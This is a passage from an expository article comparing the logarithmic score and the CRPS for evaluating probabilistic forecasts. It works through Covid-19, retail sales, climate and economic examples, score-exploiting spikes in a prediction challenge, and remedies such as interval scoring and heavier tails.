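| Model | Joint score (−2 log density) | Root mean squared error | Time (seconds) |
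|---|---|---|---|
| Full | −23.49 | 0.0000123 | 2,720.5 |
| Sparse | −10.31 | 0.000549 | 111.6 |

The scores are presumably averages, since a total over thousands of outcomes predicted this precisely would be far lower. Halving the gap of 13.18 converts it to 6.59 nats. Both measures favour the full model in this case.

The same experiment is a newer example of a good score with poor parameter estimates. The four true parameters were 3.77, 9.22, 9.92 and 9.77. The sparse model estimated 3.99, 9.11, 9.89 and 10.03. The full model, whose slow training stopped after 100 steps, estimated 1.72, 1.45, 2.15 and 2.20. The full model still forecast much better, probably because its predictions depend more on noise-free data at thousands of nearby locations than on the exact parameters.

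Fishkov and colleagues (2025) used the logarithmic score to derive measures of a regression ensemble's uncertainty that need no test outcomes, and examined the uses of each. One measure, the excess risk, is based on the average KL divergence between pairs of ensemble members. It was among the best at recognising unfamiliar inputs. An unfamiliar input received a higher value than a familiar one 83% of the time, compared with 71% for a measure based only on the predicted noise.

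The same excess risk was poor at identifying which predictions were likely to be wrong and should be withheld. It scored 0.397 on the study's measure, where lower is better, while a measure of total uncertainty based on the same logarithmic score reached 0.323. The excess risk divides the disagreement between members by the variance, which helps to explain this result. If two members' means differ by 0.2 and both predict a noise variance of 0.01, the excess risk is 1.0. With a noise variance of 1, it is only 0.01, even though the errors will be much larger. Disagreement relative to noise is a useful sign of unfamiliar inputs, but the size of an error also depends on the noise.

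The clear disagreements between marginal and joint scores therefore come from the classification experiments, where both kinds of score were available for the same methods. Similar disagreements seem likely in regression when an approximation gets the variance at each location right but simplifies the covariances. FITC, one of the approximations that Rambelli and Sigrist tested, starts by keeping the model's original variance at every location and representing the dependence between locations only through a few chosen points. A univariate score may miss much of what this loses, which matters when estimating the average temperature of a region.

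*Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* points out that a joint score over a whole test set can be very noisy, because it is a single observation of how well a model predicts a collection of that size, however many outcomes the collection contains. Dividing the test set into batches gives more observations but tests dependence only within each batch. The Testbed uses batches of ten as a compromise. The arrow-field scores come from a single simulated field, and repeating the simulation would show how much the gap of 6.59 nats varies.

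## What the score does to rankings of real forecasts

Nobody knows the true density behind a real outcome, so a difference in average score shows only who did better on the recorded cases. It doesn't show how much better anyone could have done, or whether a forecaster who gave wide distributions was being honest about uncertainty or knew less. Past forecasts can still show whether the ranking of forecasters depends on which scoring rule is used.

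### Covid-19 deaths

Buchweitz and colleagues examined this with the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub, a collection of forecasts that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used to inform policymakers. From April 2020 to March 2023, dozens of groups predicted weekly deaths in each state one to four weeks ahead. For each state, date and horizon, Buchweitz and colleagues ranked the groups by score and divided each rank by the number of groups forecasting. They averaged these values for ten leading groups.

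| Group | Place under the logarithmic score | Place under the CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 1 | 1 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 2 | 4 |
| Karlen-pypm | 3 | 3 |
| OliverWyman-Navigator | 4 | 8 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 5 | 7 |
| SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete | 6 | 2 |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 7 | 9 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 8 | 5 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 9 | 6 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 10 | 10 |

The four groups with the widest forecasts ranked on average 2 places higher under the logarithmic score than under the CRPS, and the four with the narrowest ranked on average 1.75 places lower. None of these eight groups moved the other way. The asymmetry theorems predict this pattern for most families of distributions.

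But spread doesn't explain every move. The places and the two averages together imply that the two groups with intermediate spreads also moved, one by two places and the other by three. Ten groups are too few to say how large the effect would be in another contest.

Averaging ranks prevents the largest states from dominating the CRPS and a single disastrous forecast from dominating the logarithmic score. But an average rank is not a proper score. A Gaussian forecast with half the true standard deviation scores better than the perfect forecast slightly more often than not, so if only those two were ranked, it would have the better average rank despite its worse expected score.

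Missing forecasts also complicate the rankings. In an earlier evaluation of Covid-19 forecasts that Buchweitz and colleagues cite, only 28 of 71 groups submitted full forecasts for at least 60% of the weeks. Buchweitz and colleagues write that a forecaster neither gains nor loses under the logarithmic score by skipping the cases with the largest scale. That is true of the KL divergence but not of the raw score, which also includes the entropy. A group that skips the states where deaths vary most can therefore look better than one that covers them, even if both forecast perfectly. Ranking the groups within each state and week removes this advantage.

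In a second analysis, the researchers shifted and stretched every forecast in the Hub to give it a chosen mean and spread, then scored it against standardised death counts. Forecasts that were too narrow again did better under the CRPS, while those that were too wide did better under the logarithmic score. Forecasts shifted down by one unit also got better logarithmic scores than forecasts shifted up by one unit. The researchers attribute this to skewness, since forecasts of deaths usually have a long upper tail. The mean and variance that gave the best logarithmic score differed from those of the standardised death counts because the forecasts also had the wrong shape.

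### From quantiles to densities

The groups submitted each forecast to the Hub as 23 quantiles, such as the number of deaths that the outcome has a 99% chance of not exceeding. Computing the logarithmic score requires a single density, but infinitely many densities fit the same 23 quantiles.

Buchweitz and colleagues joined the quantiles with a density made of straight segments. They added exponential tails beyond the outermost quantiles, fitting each tail to the last two quantiles on its side. They discarded forecasts whose quantiles were out of order or tied.

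The choice of tail can change the logarithmic score a great deal. Suppose a group's 97.5% and 99% quantiles are 200 and 230 deaths, and the outcome is 400. The same submitted forecast scores 13.3 with an exponential tail through those two points, 12.3 with a power-law tail and 15.0 with a Gaussian tail. Switching between these tails changes the CRPS by only about 0.2 deaths. If the group's 99% quantile had been 15 deaths lower, at 215, the score with the exponential tail would have been 5.4 nats higher, at 18.7.

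If a group is well calibrated, only 2% of outcomes should fall outside its outermost quantiles. More will fall outside if the group is overconfident, so the assumed tails affect the logarithmic scores of overconfident groups most. The analysts' choice of tail could therefore account for part of the gap between groups with wide forecasts and groups with narrow ones, though averaging ranks limits its influence. Repeating the analysis with two or three kinds of tail would show how much the ranking depends on that choice.

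### Retail sales and climate simulations

The M5 Uncertainty Competition asked teams to forecast nine quantiles of future retail sales, for single products and larger groupings. Almost 900 teams took part, and the organisers published the forecasts of the best 50. Buchweitz and colleagues converted these to densities in the same way and again found that, among the leading teams, those with the widest forecasts generally placed higher under the logarithmic score and those with the narrowest placed higher under the CRPS.

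The organisers had chosen the 50 teams by weighted quantile loss, which is closely related to the CRPS, an average of quantile losses over all levels. Teams that the logarithmic score would have favoured may therefore be missing from the published set. The analyst also has to fill in more of the density with nine quantiles than with 23. Many single products sell nothing on most days, so several of their quantiles may be zero. If the researchers discarded tied quantiles here too, they left out many of the hardest forecasts.

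Their third dataset contains simulations of past temperatures from 30 models in CMIP6, an international comparison of climate models. Each model gave 195 monthly maximum temperatures, covering the northern summers from 1950 to 2014, at each of 3,055 places. The researchers smoothed these values into a density, did the same with the observations, and shifted the model's density to match the observed mean, so that the two could differ only in spread and shape.

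Wherever a model's spread was too small, replacing it with one that was too large by the same factor improved the average KL divergence for all 30 models. For example, a spread at 80% of the observed one became 125% of it. Where the spread was too large, making it too small by the same factor improved the divergence that corresponds to the CRPS, again for all 30.

The result shows that the asymmetry also holds for distributions that aren't exactly Gaussian. It doesn't justify inflating the spreads of climate models, because the inflated spreads are still wrong. For a Gaussian, going from 80% to 125% of the true spread removes only about a quarter of the divergence, while correcting the spread would remove all of it. The distribution treated as the truth is itself estimated from 195 observations, and all 30 models are scored against those same observations, so the results are not 30 independent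 confirmations.

### Spikes on values that recur

Discarding tied quantiles avoids infinite densities but leaves near-ties. If a group's 40% and 45% quantiles are 0.001 deaths apart, the density between them is about 50, and an outcome there scores −3.9. Entrants in a machine-learning competition deliberately exploited such high densities. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006) describes the contest, which tested whether learning algorithms could produce good probabilities as well as good point predictions.

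Kohonen and Suomela (2005), in *Lessons Learned in the Challenge*, describe their approach to its three regression tasks, which involved predicting a number. In one, "Gaze", every training outcome was a whole number between 122 and 1,000. They fitted a Gaussian forecast, divided it into six brackets, and replaced one bracket with narrow peaks at the whole numbers. Each peak was 2 × 10⁻¹³ wide and had a density of 1.5 × 10¹⁰.

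Multiplying the width by the density gives a probability of 0.003 for each whole number in the bracket. A smooth forecast with the same probabilities would have a density of 0.003 there and score 5.8, while the peaks score −23.4. The gain of 29.2 nats is −log(2 × 10⁻¹³), so it depends on the width of the peaks and does not reflect any knowledge about which number will come up. Only the computer's arithmetic limits the gain. Near 1,000, double-precision numbers are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ apart, so the peaks were almost as narrow as the machine could represent. Kohonen and Suomela came second on this task, though it is unclear how much the peaks contributed.

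The trick works even when only some outcomes repeat. Suppose a smooth forecast scores 2.0 on every case, and 10% of the outcomes are exactly zero. The forecaster moves 1% of the probability into a spike of width 10⁻¹⁰ at zero. The other cases now score 2.01, but the zeros score −18.4, so the average falls from 2.0 to about −0.03. Each further tenfold narrowing of the spike lowers the average by another 0.23 nats.

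The simplest remedy is the one for rounded temperatures, which is to score the probability of an interval. For whole numbers, a grader can use

−log [F(y + ½) − F(y − ½)],

where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function. In the "Gaze" example, the spiked forecast and the smooth one both give the interval a probability of 0.003, so both score 5.8. The result is an ordinary logarithmic score for a list of outcomes, so it is strictly proper for the interval probabilities and can't fall below zero. The cost is that it ignores how a forecast distributes probability within an interval, which doesn't matter if the data are rounded to that width anyway.

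The grader has to fix the intervals in advance instead of using the gaps between each group's own quantiles. In the Covid-19 forecasts, most of those gaps have a probability of 5% by construction, so an outcome in any of these would score 3.0 however wide the gap was. A group could then widen its gaps until they covered almost any outcome.

Kohonen and Suomela recommend using the CRPS instead of or alongside the logarithmic score. Concentrating the probability for each whole number into a spike hardly changes the cumulative distribution, so it barely improves a forecast's CRPS.

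### How one outcome can decide an average

Kohonen and Suomela came last in another task, "Stereopsis", because of a single test case. The data seemed to describe a target that a camera had viewed at ten distances. Their method first decided which of the ten distances applied, then predicted a narrow Gaussian around a fitted surface. It had classified every validation case correctly and by a wide margin, so they treated the classification as certain. They predicted 499 of the 500 test cases well, but in the other they chose the wrong distance and the loss was enormous.

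The loss was so large because the Gaussian penalty grows with the square of the error. The table shows this penalty relative to an outcome at the mean, and the amount it adds to an average over 500 cases. The last column shows the corresponding penalty for a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation.

| Distance from the mean | Gaussian penalty (nats) | Added to an average over 500 cases | Student t penalty (nats) |
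|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 4.5 | 0.009 | 4.3 |
| 6 standard deviations | 18 | 0.036 | 7.4 |
| 10 standard deviations | 50 | 0.10 | 9.8 |
| 100 standard deviations | 5,000 | 10 | 21.3 |

A miss of 10 standard deviations is enough to reverse many close comparisons. A miss of 100 is plausible when a method confuses two well-separated classes, and the forecaster can't make up for it elsewhere, because the other 499 forecasts would each need about 22,000 times the density at the outcome.

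Economic forecasts have the same problem in an unusual quarter. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar, 2025) tests a model in which the distribution of economic shocks can become lopsided and this lopsidedness can affect growth and inflation. It compares the model with a restricted version in which lopsidedness has no such effect. For US gross national product, the fuller model's cumulative gain in log score was 9.8 during the high inflation that began in the 1970s and 1,108.2 during the Covid-19 period. The Covid-19 gain averaged 221.6 per quarter, which implies that the period covered only five quarters.

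If these are ordinary logarithmic scores, 221.6 nats is the penalty for an outcome 21 standard deviations from the centre of a Gaussian. The gain therefore reflects how little probability the restricted model gave the outcomes more than how well the fuller model predicted them. The results are also erratic across forecast horizons. On a tail-weighted version of the score, the fuller model was 29.9% worse than the restricted one at one quarter ahead and 66.7% better at two, although the root mean squared errors differed by only about 1% at those horizons.

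The penalty is still reasonable, because a bank that relied on the restricted model would have been badly unprepared in 2020. But five quarters from one crisis are weak evidence about the next crisis and almost no evidence about ordinary years. Ferreira and colleagues report the gain separately for each period, so a reader can see the results for both the crisis and ordinary years.

### Remedies and properness

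The forecaster can fix much of this without changing the scoring rule. In the "Stereopsis" task, Kohonen and Suomela could have split 0.5% of the probability among the other nine distances, since an error rate of 0.5% is plausible even for a method that made no errors in 500 validation cases. This would have added 0.005 nats to the score of each well-predicted case. If the missed outcome lay near the centre of one of the other nine Gaussians, the miss would have added about 7.5 nats instead of perhaps thousands.

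Using a heavier-tailed distribution has a similar effect when the forecaster can't say what might go wrong. If outcomes are actually Gaussian, the Student t in the table scores about 0.04 nats per case worse than the correct Gaussian, which is an acceptable loss in a field where large surprises happen. Both changes leave the score strictly proper because they alter only the forecast.

The grader could instead cap the score, which has the same effect as setting a minimum density, but a cap makes the score improper for continuous forecasts too. With a cap of 5 nats, a forecaster who believes that the outcome follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 gets the best expected score by cutting off both tails at about 2.5 standard deviations and spreading that probability over the rest of the range. The gain is only about 0.008 nats, so few people would bother to cheat, but the reported forecast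 would rule out events to which the forecaster assigns a total probability of 1.3%. Automatic model selection with a capped score would favor models with this fault.

Mixing a small uniform probability into every forecast before scoring it gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. For a yes-or-no event, a grader might keep 99% of the forecast and divide the remaining 1% equally between the two outcomes. A forecaster who believes the event has a 5% chance should then report 4.5%, because the grader's adjustment will bring it back to 5%. The distortion is small for common events, but when the forecaster believes the probability is below 0.5%, the best report is zero.

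The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, and its penalty grows only in proportion to the error. For a Gaussian forecast, a miss of 10 standard deviations has a CRPS of 9.4 standard deviations, and a miss of 100 has a CRPS of 99.4. In a test of 500 otherwise perfect forecasts, the larger miss would raise the average from 0.56 to about 0.76 without dominating it. However, the CRPS penalizes narrow forecasts only lightly, which is a drawback in a score meant to discourage overconfidence.

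Of these options, giving the forecast better tails seems preferable, with the CRPS reported as a second score. A grader who can't change the forecasts can publish the average score with and without the few worst cases. The trimmed average isn't a proper score, so it should be used only to show how much those cases affect the result.

### What forecasters use now

Atmospheric scientists mostly use the CRPS, and Buchweitz and colleagues give two reasons. A centre that runs an ensemble can calculate the CRPS from the members without constructing a density. The CRPS also stays proper under the simplest way of giving more weight to certain outcomes, such as extreme heat.

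The logarithmic score is no longer proper under the same treatment. Suppose the outcome is low, middling or high, with true probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, and a grader who cares about extremes counts the score only when the outcome is low or high. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.46, where lower is better. A forecast of 50%, 0% and 50% has a better expected score of 0.14, even though it rules out the most likely outcome. Also scoring "middling" as a single event would restore properness.

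Epidemiologists commonly use the logarithmic score, but the weighted interval score has recently become popular for epidemic forecasts. It adds up the widths of a forecast's central intervals and adds a penalty when the outcome falls outside them. It is closely related to the CRPS. It suits collections like the Covid-19 Hub because graders can calculate it from the submitted quantiles without assuming anything about the tails.

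Economists often report both main scores, the logarithmic score and the CRPS. Ferreira and colleagues follow earlier studies in doing so, and they emphasise versions weighted towards both tails because they want to evaluate forecasts of extreme outcomes. One of the two papers they cite for the weighting proposes multiplying the logarithmic score by a weight, which has the flaw shown in the three-outcome example. Their weighted CRPS is therefore safer evidence. By that measure, the fuller model's inflation forecasts were 6–14% better at six to eight quarters ahead.

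Insurers care most about the largest claims, but every proper score is limited in how well it can compare forecasts of them. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, cite proofs that two forecasts can have arbitrarily close expected scores even when their tails shrink at different rates. For example, replacing one-millionth of a Gaussian forecast with a very heavy-tailed distribution greatly increases the probability of enormous losses, but if outcomes are Gaussian, it worsens the expected logarithmic score by at most about 0.000001 nats.

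Bladt and Øhlenschlæger therefore score only the largest claims, after dividing each by a high threshold taken from the data. They prefer the CRPS where the tail's density is hard to compute. They used the method to rank five candidate models on US car-accident injury claims. The ranking stayed the same when they split the policyholders by one characteristic but changed when they split them by another.
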